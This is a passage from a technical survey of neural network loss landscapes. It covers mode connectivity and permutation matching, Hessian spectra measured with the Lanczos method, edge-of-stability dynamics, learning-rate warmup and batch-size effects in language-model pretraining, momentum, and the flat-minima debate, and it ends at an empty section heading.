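With this method, Li and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without skip connections. Without them, the 20-layer network's loss surface was a smooth bowl, while the deeper networks had jagged surfaces on which the slope often didn't point towards the centre. With skip connections, the bowls at 20 and 110 layers had almost the same shape and size. Widening the layers also smoothed the plots. The plots fit the training results, since SGD couldn't train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

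Li and colleagues suggest that this depends on where training starts. Typical starting weights give a loss below 2.5, and the bowls of the smooth networks rise to a loss of 4 or more, so training starts inside the bowl. The bowls of the jagged networks are shallower, so training may start outside them, where the gradient carries little information. Li and colleagues also used the plots to compare the flatness of different minima, but measuring curvature directly is a better way to do this.

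### What a plane leaves out

A plane through the 56-layer ResNet, which has 855,770 weights, leaves out 855,768 directions. A bump in the plot is real, but when the plot shows a bowl, the loss may still fall in directions outside the plane, because the curvature along a random direction is roughly the average of all the curvatures.

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, took 10,000 random two-dimensional slices through an artificial saddle with 1,000 directions that curve upwards and 800 that curve downwards equally strongly. Only about 0.5% of the slices showed a saddle, and nearly all the others looked like minima.

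The same happened with trained networks. Random planes through ResNet-56 showed a minimum, but the Hessian's eigenvalues there ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9, so the point was on a saddle. In DenseNet-121, a network of about 7 million weights with many skip connections, they ranged from −109.1 to 1,937.5. A short move along the direction of most negative curvature cut the training loss to less than a tenth of its value, although the loss on new images was high at that point.

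Li and colleagues had anticipated the problem and checked the eigenvalues across their plots. Wherever the surface looked like a bowl, the negative eigenvalues were very small compared with the positive ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the DenseNet-121 result shows that the loss can fall a long way even along a direction that curves down only gently.

A plot along two random directions also captures hardly any of the movement during training, because random directions in 855,770 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.001. Li and colleagues instead chose the two directions that best fitted the training path, and these captured between 40% and 90% of the movement.

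### Bending the path

For a path θ(t) that runs from solution A at t = 0 to solution B at t = 1, the barrier is

max over t of [ L(θ(t)) − ((1 − t)·L(A) + t·L(B)) ],

the largest rise above a straight line drawn between the two end losses. The barrier between the solutions themselves is the smallest value that any path achieves. Nobody can try every path, so a fitted path gives only an upper bound.

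Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found low paths by training the path itself:

1. Train two networks from different random starts and keep both fixed.
2. Place a third weight setting halfway between them, and join it to each network with a straight segment.
3. Pick a random point on this bent line, compute the gradient of the loss there, and move the bend so that the loss falls.
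4. Repeat until the loss along the path stops falling.

In the linear network with two weights, the barrier between (2, ½) and (½, 2) is 0.32 along the straight line and 0.016 along a path that bends at (1, 1).

On CIFAR-10, the error halfway along the straight line between two trained VGG-16 networks was 90%, no better than guessing. The worst error on the line was 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a wide ResNet. Along the fitted paths, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. These paths aren't unique. Two paths fitted between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart.

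The points on a path also compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end network with those of a network 40% of the way along, and this average was as accurate as the average of both ends. Rescaling ReLU units alone can't explain the paths, because it leaves a network's function unchanged.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same result with the elastic-band method from chemistry that Mehta and colleagues used on XOR. They moved each point of the band downhill only at right angles to the band, so that the points didn't slide along it away from high-loss regions. They then inserted extra points wherever the loss between neighbours was unexpectedly high. Finding one path took about as much computation as training the network once. To save computation, they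 joined paths end to end. If one path connects network A to B and another connects B to C, the highest loss on the joined path from A to C is at most the higher of the two barriers.

They connected ten solutions for each of several image networks. The table gives the average training loss at the solutions and at the highest points of the paths, and how much the test error rose at those points.

| Network and data | Loss at the ends | Highest loss on the path | Rise in test error (percentage points) |
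|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, 12 channels, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 2.0 |
| 100-layer DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.8 |

The barriers are tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. They generally shrank as the networks got wider and deeper. However, they aren't negligible compared with the loss at the solutions. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the highest loss on the path is seven times the loss at its ends.

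Draxler and colleagues use XOR to explain why spare capacity makes it easier to connect trained networks by low-loss paths. If a network has only two hidden units, A and B, they can't swap roles without the network misclassifying some input along the way. An idle third unit can stand in for B during the swap, much as a spare unit does in Nguyen's proof that sublevel sets are connected. That proof requires more first-layer units than training examples, but the experiments found low-loss paths in far narrower networks.

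### When a straight line is enough

Two solutions are linearly connected if the straight line between them has almost no barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when this happens for two runs with the same starting weights. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They called the network stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points anywhere on the line between the two trained copies.

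With k = 0, only a small MNIST network was stable. For the others, the error along the line between the copies rose to the level of guessing, although the copies had started from identical weights. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 steps (3% of training), VGG-16 after 1,000 steps (1.5%), and ResNet-50 after 20% of training. To check whether later copies were stable only because they had less time to drift apart, the researchers repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with full-length training after the split, and the results were the same. After this early phase, the order of the examples no longer affects which linearly connected region the run ends in.

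Frankle and colleagues used this to explain when one can remove most of a network's weights and retrain the rest to full accuracy. In their experiments, the sparsest subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable.

### Matching hidden units

Networks trained from different random starts are usually not linearly connected, largely because their hidden units are in different orders. For example, a network with two ReLU units and no biases can be written as two pairs of incoming and outgoing weights. The network with units (1, 1) and (−1, 1) outputs |x|, and so does the same network with its units swapped, (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Averaging the weights of these two networks gives (0, 1) and (0, 1), which outputs zero for every input. Swapping the second network's units back before averaging gives the original network.

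Now let the second network have units (−2, ½) and (½, 2), which also give |x|. With training examples 1 and −1, both with correct answer 1, the plain average has a summed squared error of 1.06. The better pairing of units is the one with the higher score, where the score is the sum of the products of corresponding weights in paired units. The original order scores 0 and the swapped order scores 5, so swapping is better. The average then has units (0.75, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0.75) and outputs 1.125|x|, with an error of 0.03. The remaining error comes from the different scales of the units, which no reordering can fix.

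In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that any two SGD solutions of a wide enough network are, with high probability, linearly connected once the units of one are reordered to match the other. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) then showed how to find such an order. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, but finding the best pairing is a standard assignment problem that a computer solves quickly. One method compares the units' weights, as in the example, another compares their outputs on sample data, and a third adjusts the order to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. In deep networks, reordering one layer affects the next, so matching by weights has to cycle through the layers until the orders stop changing.

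*Git Re-Basin* entirely removed the loss barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 by reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's. Entezari and colleagues had demonstrated this only for networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST. But according to *BUMP* (2026), the method worked only for networks that used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual.

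Averaging two ordinary networks can fail partly because it weakens the signals inside them. If two matched units have outputs with the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance. If each of ten layers lost a quarter in this way, about 6% would remain. In *REPAIR* (2022), Keller Jordan and colleagues found such a collapse in averaged networks, whose deeper units gave nearly the same output for every input. They fixed it by rescaling the units to match the statistics of the original networks, which made matching and averaging work for networks with other kinds of normalisation, or none.

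There is also evidence that differences in the order of hidden units are the main obstacle. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), if some weights of each unit are fixed so that no two units are interchangeable, independently trained networks are linearly connected without any matching. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) gives a theoretical example using linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. Their zero-loss solutions can fall into separate pieces, according to the signs of certain determinants. Swapping two hidden units reverses such a sign, so any two solutions can be connected after reordering units.

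Still, reordering may not explain everything. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a different mechanism, in which the two networks' computations run almost independently inside the merged network.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, have symmetries beyond the reordering of units. Their layers pass information through a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Rotating this list doesn't change the output if every layer that writes to it or reads from it is adjusted to match, provided that the normalisation depends only on the list's length as a vector. A method that only reorders units can't undo such a rotation. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) therefore also matched rotations and other invertible maps. They reported the first straight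 paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models.

For GPT-2, "low" still meant a clear loss of quality. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights on five text collections, using two optimisers. AdamW is Adam with a rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Muon is a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. They aligned pairs of models by Theus's method and measured the barrier, first on a straight line and then on a line with one trained bend, averaged over five runs:

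| Training text | AdamW, straight | AdamW, one bend | Muon, straight | Muon, one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A rise of 0.45 in cross-entropy means that the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) about 36% less probability. A rise of 0.05 means about 5% less. So in these models a low-loss path connects the aligned solutions, but it is curved.

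*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) develops a matching algorithm for mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input through only some of their parts. It also notes that, in earlier experiments with ResNets, matching worked better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones. Draxler and colleagues found that depth lowers the barriers on curved paths. Depth therefore seems to make networks easier to connect by a curved path but harder to connect by a straight one.

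### The optimiser affects which solutions a run reaches

In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Jianneng Yu and Alexandre Morozov compared solutions from SGD with those from L-BFGS, which estimates curvature. They trained four networks on MNIST, each with tens of thousands of weights: a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, LeNet, a recurrent network that reads each image in 28 steps, and an autoencoder trained to reproduce its input. SGD used batches of 64 images. L-BFGS used the whole training set at every step and searched for the best step length.

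For each network, they ran both optimisers from 75 random starts and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They saved each solution twice, at the step with the lowest training loss and at the step with the lowest test loss. From each resulting set of 48 they drew 300 random pairs and joined them by a path of the form

θ(t) = t·θ_A + (1 − t)·θ_B + b₁ sin(πt) + … + b₁₀ sin(10πt).

The sine terms are zero at both ends, so the path always connects the two solutions. Fitting adjusts the vectors b₁ to b₁₀ to lower the total loss at 50 points along the path, with a small penalty that keeps the path short and smooth. Yu and Morozov then recorded the highest loss on the path.

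This height was lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions in every network except the autoencoder. L-BFGS fitted the training data much more closely in all four networks, but the versions saved at the lowest test loss did about equally well on new images for both optimisers. The height is the loss itself, not the rise above the loss at the ends of the path. The comparison therefore understates the difference for the fully trained solutions, because the L-BFGS paths start at a lower loss and still reach a higher one.

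Yu and Morozov suggest that the autoencoder is an exception because L-BFGS didn't overfit strongly there. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because training longer with L-BFGS, from the point of lowest test loss to the point of lowest training loss, raised the loss along the paths in only two of the four networks.

The L-BFGS solutions also had larger weights. In the fully trained recurrent network, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.73 for L-BFGS and 0.32 for SGD. The centres of the two groups were close together, and the L-BFGS solutions formed a wider shell around the SGD ones. This could explain part of the difference in height. A good route may be harder to fit with ten sine terms over a longer distance, and large weights make wrong answers more confident, which greatly increases the cross-entropy loss. The paths also joined networks whose units had not been matched.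 Because the optimisers differ both in their use of curvature and in the noise from small batches, the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimiser can select one region over another. If AdamW converges, no weight in its solution exceeds a limit set by the strength of weight decay. For Muon, the limit applies instead to how much a weight matrix can stretch any input. In a wide enough network with one hidden ReLU layer, the zero-loss solutions within either limit form a connected set. The two sets may or may not overlap, but both lie in the same connected region of zero loss.

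In a narrow network, trained solutions can be separate, with no low-loss path between them. Zhang and colleagues' example has two hidden ReLU units without biases, and its training inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, all with nonzero targets. Each unit can respond to x or to −x but never to both, so the units must split each pair between them. To switch from one input to the other, a unit has to pass through a point where it responds to neither. At that point the other unit can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the network outputs zero for the remaining one. For suitable data, AdamW and Muon end up with different splits, and any path between their solutions reaches a loss of at least ½.

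GPT-2 behaved like the wide networks in this theory. Zhang and colleagues found a bent path between a solution trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon, along which the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. One layer's weight matrix changed steadily along the path, from AdamW's typical form, with a few dominant directions, to Muon's more even one. Some models in the middle of the path did better on text from other sources than expected from the models at the two ends.

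### One connected basin?

Draxler and colleagues describe the solutions as a single connected component of the landscape, but whether that is right depends on the loss level. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, their paths show that the ten solutions are connected at a loss of about 0.3. At 0.05, just above the loss of the solutions themselves, nobody has shown that they are connected or ruled it out, since a better path might exist. The paths also only join successfully trained networks, so the experiments give no information about bad minima like those Safran and Shamir found.

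"A connected region of low loss, with many bends" describes the evidence better than "basin", which is misleading if it suggests a bowl. In a bowl, the midpoint of two low points is also low, but averaging the weights of two trained networks often gives a network that does no better than guessing.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of Entezari's conjecture that trained networks share a single basin once their neurons are reordered. In the weak version, every pair of networks has some order that connects them without a barrier. In the strong version, each network has a single order that works for all pairs at once. If only the weak version holds, networks B and C may still have a barrier between them after one matches both to A. Successful tests on pairs therefore support only the weak version, and *Git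 Re-Basin* itself gives a counterexample to the single-basin theory.

The difference matters when merging more than two networks. *Git Re-Basin* does this by repeatedly matching each network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may not lie in a low-loss region, since the networks aren't yet aligned. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes more computation.

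The most useful thing to know before merging models is whether they share a training history. Copies of one partly trained network usually end up in the same linearly connected region, so their weights can often be averaged directly. *Model Merging* (2026) therefore treats the barrier on the straight line between models as the key measure. Independently trained models must be matched first, and often need their signals repaired or a bent path as well. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) lists merging, continual learning and federated learning (in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data) among the uses of matching.

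Connected solutions are useful even without merging. Garipov and colleagues took a trained network, moved it around the low-loss region by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, saved copies along the way and averaged their predictions. With five extra passes through ImageNet, this method lowered the error rate of a pretrained ResNet-50 by 0.56%.

Matching the parents' units before crossover could also help genetic algorithms with competing conventions by preventing children like (A, A). But loss barriers remain between GPT-2 models even after alignment, which suggests that, in large networks, a child halfway between two good parents would often still be worse than either.

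## Measurements of curvature during training

The curvature around an optimiser's current position limits how long its steps can be. The Hessian describes the curvature in every direction, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with 150 million weights the distinct entries would fill about 45 petabytes.

### Eigenvalues without the matrix

Researchers get around this by computing only the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector v. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

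Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

At the saddle of the two-weight network, take v = (1, 0). Moving w up by ε changes the slope for a to about −ε, and moving w down by ε changes it to about +ε. The slope for w stays at zero in both cases. So Hv = (0, −1), the first column of the Hessian.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, apply this formula to language models and show that the measured spectrum depends on ε. On a model with 160 million weights, a few large eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. When ε is very small, rounding errors dominate the difference between the gradients, and when it is large, the formula averages the curvature over too long a distance.

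If the curvatures are 100 and 1, each product multiplies the steep part of v by 100 and the flat part by 1, so repeated products soon leave only the steepest direction. The Lanczos method gets more out of the same products:

1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply it by the Hessian and record α₁, the overlap (dot product) of the result with q₁.
3. Subtract the part of the result that lies along the vectors found so far. Record the length β₁ of what remains, and rescale it to length 1 to get q₂.
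4. Repeat m times, then build a small m × m table with the α values on the diagonal and the β values next to it.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of the small table. Each one represents a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the table's eigenvectors show roughly how large the group is.

For the curvatures 100 and 1, starting from (1, 1)/√2, the method gives α₁ = 50.5, β₁ = 49.5 and α₂ = 50.5. The matrix with rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5) has eigenvalues of exactly 100 and 1. With millions of weights, m steps give only m eigenvalue estimates, and the extreme ones become accurate first. As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest.

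Rounding errors make the vectors stop being perpendicular, which produces "ghost" copies of eigenvalues already found. For this reason, *HessFormer* (2025) could not go beyond ten steps on a 70-billion-weight model. Granziol and Juarev also used ten steps, on a 120-billion-weight model from OpenAI, which resolved eigenvalues only down to about a hundredth of the largest. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studied a much smaller model but kept every vector, which took about 750 gigabytes per saved copy of the model. This allowed 1,200 steps and resolved eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest.

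### What the spectra look like

Levent Sagun and colleagues computed exact Hessian spectra for small networks in 2016 and 2017. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, a few were far larger, and the negative ones were small compared with the largest positive ones. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues, and separately Vardan Papyan, then used the Lanczos method on image classifiers and found that the number of large eigenvalues roughly matched the number of classes.

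The Hessian of the two-weight network shows why so many eigenvalues are near zero. With one training example, write f for the output, y for the correct answer and g for the list of slopes of f. Then

H = 2ggᵀ + 2(f − y)∇²f.

The first term of the Hessian is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the output as linear in the weights and has no negative eigenvalues. The second term comes from the curvature of the network's output with respect to the weights and is zero when the output matches the target. At w = 1 and a = 0.657, where the loss is zero, the eigenvalues are 1.31 across the valley and 0 along its floor. With N examples, a single output and zero squared error, at most N eigenvalues can be nonzero, so a network with many more weights than examples has mostly flat directions.

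A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues used Adam to train a 12-layer transformer with 150 million weights and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens on 3 billion tokens of web text. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum had a head of roughly 8,192 large eigenvalues, separated from the rest. These mostly involved the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. With batches of 1,024, Adam's rescaling of the weights removed this split.

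Below the head, the eigenvalues followed a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to 1/i^0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 1/i^0.65 for the full Hessian. This shape was the same for every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling. The small eigenvalues of language models therefore decline gradually, with no point where the landscape becomes flat, so the description "many values near zero" is a little misleading.

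The evidence on negative curvature is mixed. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest negative curvature in their language models was less than a tenth of the strongest positive curvature. When Meterez and colleagues included Adam's rescaling, they found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64, and much larger with batches of 1,024. They suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its past gradients, which is close to zero for these neurons, so the rescaling greatly magnifies even slight curvature.

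### Conditioning

The loss L = ½(100x² + y²) has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to shrink a hundredfold. The best step size is η = 2/101, which shrinks both by 2% per step and takes about 230 steps. Above η = 0.02, x grows. At η = 0.021, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest direction determines the training time, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio of the two curvatures.

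The spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured covers about six orders of magnitude. With a step size that suits the steepest direction, plain gradient descent would need about 4.6 million steps to shrink the error a hundredfold in a direction a million times flatter. This slowness matters because the flat directions account for most of the remaining loss. On a quadratic, moving along a direction with slope g and curvature λ can lower the loss by up to g²/2λ. When the directions were ranked from steepest to flattest at the end of training, this quantity was at least a quarter as large at ten times a given rank, and there are ten times as many directions around that rank.

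Dividing each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, as Adam does, can fix bad conditioning when the steep direction lines up with a single weight, as in the example with x and y. If the valley runs diagonally, the Hessian is the one from the Lanczos example, with rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). The loss then looks equally steep along both weights, so rescaling them one at a time doesn't help.

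Some optimisers instead estimate curvature one layer or block at a time and ignore the links between blocks. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption on a language model with 600 million weights in 28 blocks. For each block, they compared how its gradient changed when all the weights moved in a random direction with how it changed when only that block moved. The two changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, compared with about 0.19 expected if links between blocks were as strong as those within them. So most of the change in a block's gradient came from moving the other blocks, and the block-by-block estimate is poor for a random direction.

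### The edge of stability

The curvature of a network's loss changes during training, unlike that of a quadratic. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied gradient descent on the whole training set at a fixed step size η. The sharpness rose to about 2/η (200 for a step size of 0.01) and then hovered there for much of the run. They called this regime the edge of stability. The loss went up on some steps but kept falling over longer stretches, whereas on a quadratic any sharpness above 2/η makes the weights diverge.

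The linear network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows how instability limits sharpness. On its valley floor the sharpness is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 8.5 at (2, ½) and 4 at (1, 1). Suppose gradient descent starts at (2, 0.51) with a step size of 0.3, for which the sharpness limit is 6.7. At first the weights swing across the valley, and each swing is about 1.5 times as large as the one before. By the ninth step the loss has risen from 0.0004 to 0.62. Then the swings die down, and after 16 steps the weights are close to (1.42, 0.70), where the sharpness is 5.0. The instability has moved them along the valley to a place flat enough for the step size. In real networks, training keeps pushing the sharpness up, so it hovers near the limit.

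The reason is that the swings don't quite cancel. Suppose the weights alternate between two points at distance x on either side of the floor, along the steepest direction. The average of the two gradients is approximately ∇L + ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness, so the average step lowers the sharpness as well as the loss. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Alex Damian and colleagues use this idea to describe the smoothed path of an optimiser by a differential equation. In the simplest case, with one unstable direction, the equation is

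dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the variance of the swings. Nobody has to fit σ², because it must take whatever value keeps S at 2/η. The equation thus predicts both the smoothed path and the size of the swings, and in experiments it accurately predicted the long-term paths of real networks. Solving it takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks on small data sets. It also becomes less accurate at very large step sizes, works better for squared error than for cross-entropy, and may fail for ReLU networks.

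### Stability with small batches

Large models train on batches, and the resulting noise can make training unstable at a smaller step size than gradient descent on all the data. Suppose half of the training examples have the loss ½θ² and the other half 3θ²/2. The average curvature is 2, so gradient descent on all the data is stable up to a step size of η = 1. With one random example per step, θ changes by a factor of 1 − η or 1 − 3η. The average square of this factor is 1 − 4η + 5η², which exceeds 1 when η is above 0.8.

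Cai and colleagues tested whether language models train near their stability limit. They took saved copies of models with up to 787 million weights, replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, and continued training on that at different multiples of the real learning rate. They first had to neutralise the negative curvature, because the component along a direction with curvature −λ grows by a factor of 1 + ηλ at every step, however small the learning rate η is. In one example, training on the quadratic stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Most runs were near the stability limit by this test, except those with small batches or those whose learning rate had decayed far enough.

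Meterez and colleagues think Cai's test missed an instability at small batch sizes because it ran for at most 50 steps, which cover little text when batches are small. They varied the batch size and learning rate by factors from ¼ to 4 and ran each combination for a tenth of the training budget. With batches of 1 and 64, halving the batch size had roughly the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which suggests noise was the cause. With batches of 1,024, only the learning rate mattered. In every case, training was within about a factor of two of the stability limit. The result depends on removing the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged.

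They also tested how well a quadratic approximation of the loss predicts training, keeping only the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature to avoid divergence. From a checkpoint saved after 80% of training, the approximation predicted the further fall in loss to within 10% for the next 5% to 6.5% of the run. From checkpoints saved in the first half, it mostly failed almost immediately. Curvature measured at a point is therefore a much better guide to the landscape late in pretraining than early on.

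### Pretraining goes from sharp to flat

Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness rise early in training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found the opposite when they used AdamW to train LLaMA-2-style transformers with 93 million and 170 million weights on educational web text. Sharpness was very low at the start and jumped after the first step, then fell steeply while the loss along a random direction became flatter.

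Practitioners usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which is called warmup. When Zhou and colleagues cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, and higher peak learning rates produced higher spikes. The same happened with Muon, so AdamW isn't the cause. They argue that the model must leave the sharp region before it can tolerate large steps. For peak learning rates from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak. At 2⁻⁷ it was 1,024 steps, the same as at 2⁻⁸.

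Increasing the learning rate may cause some of the flattening that Zhou and colleagues treat as a precondition for larger steps. As the learning rate η rises, the edge-of-stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, falls, and instability pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

Later in training the batch size mattered most. They trained the larger model for 20,480 steps with batches of between 0.49 and 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches reached a lower loss in a narrower basin, and smaller batches a higher loss in a wider one. In their theory, which assumes tiny steps and a simple form of noise, the optimiser favours the basin with the smallest value of

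F = L + (τ/2) log det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom, det H is the product of all the curvatures, and the noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose basin A has a loss of 1.00 and basin B has a loss of 1.02, but B is 1% flatter in each of 1,000 directions. The log determinants differ by 9.95, so B wins if τ is above 0.004 and A wins if it is below.

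The theory implies that dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing both by a factor of 4 should have the same effect. These three schedules gave nearly identical loss curves, while dividing the learning rate by only 4 gave a different one. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training. Raising the batch size in steps to 7.8 million tokens gave almost the same final loss as using that size throughout, while training on about a quarter as much text. This is good evidence that noise governs the late phase, but weaker evidence about the width of the basins, because Zhou and colleagues measured width along a random direction without rescaling it as the weights changed.

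### Momentum in a river valley

Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proposed the "river valley" picture of language-model training. The river is a path of low loss that slopes gently downhill between steep walls. Large steps move the weights quickly along the river but also make them bounce between the walls, which raises the loss. When the learning rate drops at the end, the bouncing stops and the progress along the river shows up as lower loss. This explains why it works well to hold the learning rate high and then cut it sharply.

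In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of momentum. Their optimiser moves the weights by −ηm, where m is a running average of the gradient, updated as m ← βm + (1 − β)∇L. Across the valley, the gradient changes sign at each step, so averaging shrinks it by a factor of (1 − β)/(1 + β). Along the river, the gradient hardly changes, so averaging leaves it almost unchanged. Momentum therefore raises the largest stable step size by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9. This factor was already known for quadratics, and Lu and colleagues proved that it still holds in a curved valley if the river is flat enough and bends slowly enough.

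In the quadratic with curvatures 100 and 1, momentum with β = 0.9 raises the step-size limit from 0.02 to 0.38. With a step size of 0.2, the swings in both directions shrink by about 5% per step, and the error falls a hundredfold in about 90 steps, compared with 230 without momentum.

They tested the theory on a language model with about 20 million weights, trained on 0.5 billion tokens of simple children's stories. These are the final losses with stochastic gradient descent:

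| β | Training loss, step size 0.1 | Training loss, step size 1 | Loss on new text, step size 0.1 | Loss on new text, step size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.867 | diverged | 2.066 | diverged |
| 0.9 | 1.843 | 1.594 | 2.065 | 1.781 |
| 0.95 | 1.840 | 1.602 | 2.073 | 1.783 |

Momentum made almost no difference at the same step size, but helped by permitting a step ten times larger. The curve that Lu and colleagues fitted to the largest stable step sizes rises by a factor of about 4.6 between β = 0 and β = 0.9, less than the theory's ideal of 19. For Adam, it rises by a factor of only about 1.3.

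The theory also assumes a river with one flat direction and steep directions everywhere else. Measured spectra instead have a few steep directions and a long, gradual tail of flatter ones. The river valley is therefore best understood as a model of how steep and flat directions interact, not as a description of the whole landscape.

### The dispute over flat minima

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in the 1990s that networks in flat minima do better on new data. The usual argument is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at a minimum with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.005 at one with a curvature of 1. In 2017, Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that networks trained on batches of a tenth of the data ended in sharper minima and did worse on new examples than networks trained on batches of 256,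 although both fitted the training data. They concluded that the noise of small batches helps training avoid sharp minima.

In the same year, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness depends on how the network is parameterised. In the one-unit ReLU network used earlier to explain filter normalisation, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they perform equally well on new data, but their sharpness is 4 and about 200 respectively. Further rescaling can make the sharpness of any such minimum arbitrarily large without changing the function.

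The objection rules out sharpness as the cause of good performance on new data, but the two could still be correlated among the solutions that training reaches. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.3 could not stay at (10, 0.1), for example. Later tests have given mixed results. In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image networks and compared over 40 possible predictors of performance on new data, and some of those based on sharpness were among the best. Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton found in 2022 that larger learning rates reduced sharpness at every batch size, but could stop improving performance on new data when batches were large. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues used measures that rescaling doesn't affect, on larger and more recent networks, and found that sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning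 rate than with performance on new data.

Flatness often accompanies good performance when both result from the same training choice, such as a higher learning rate, but reaching a flatter minimum by other means doesn't guarantee better results on new data. The case for seeking flat minima is also weaker in language-model pretraining. These models see most of their text only once, so the training loss is already close to the loss on new text, and a flat minimum can do little to reduce the difference. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the deeper and narrower basins had the lower loss on held-out text.

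### Sharpness-aware minimisation

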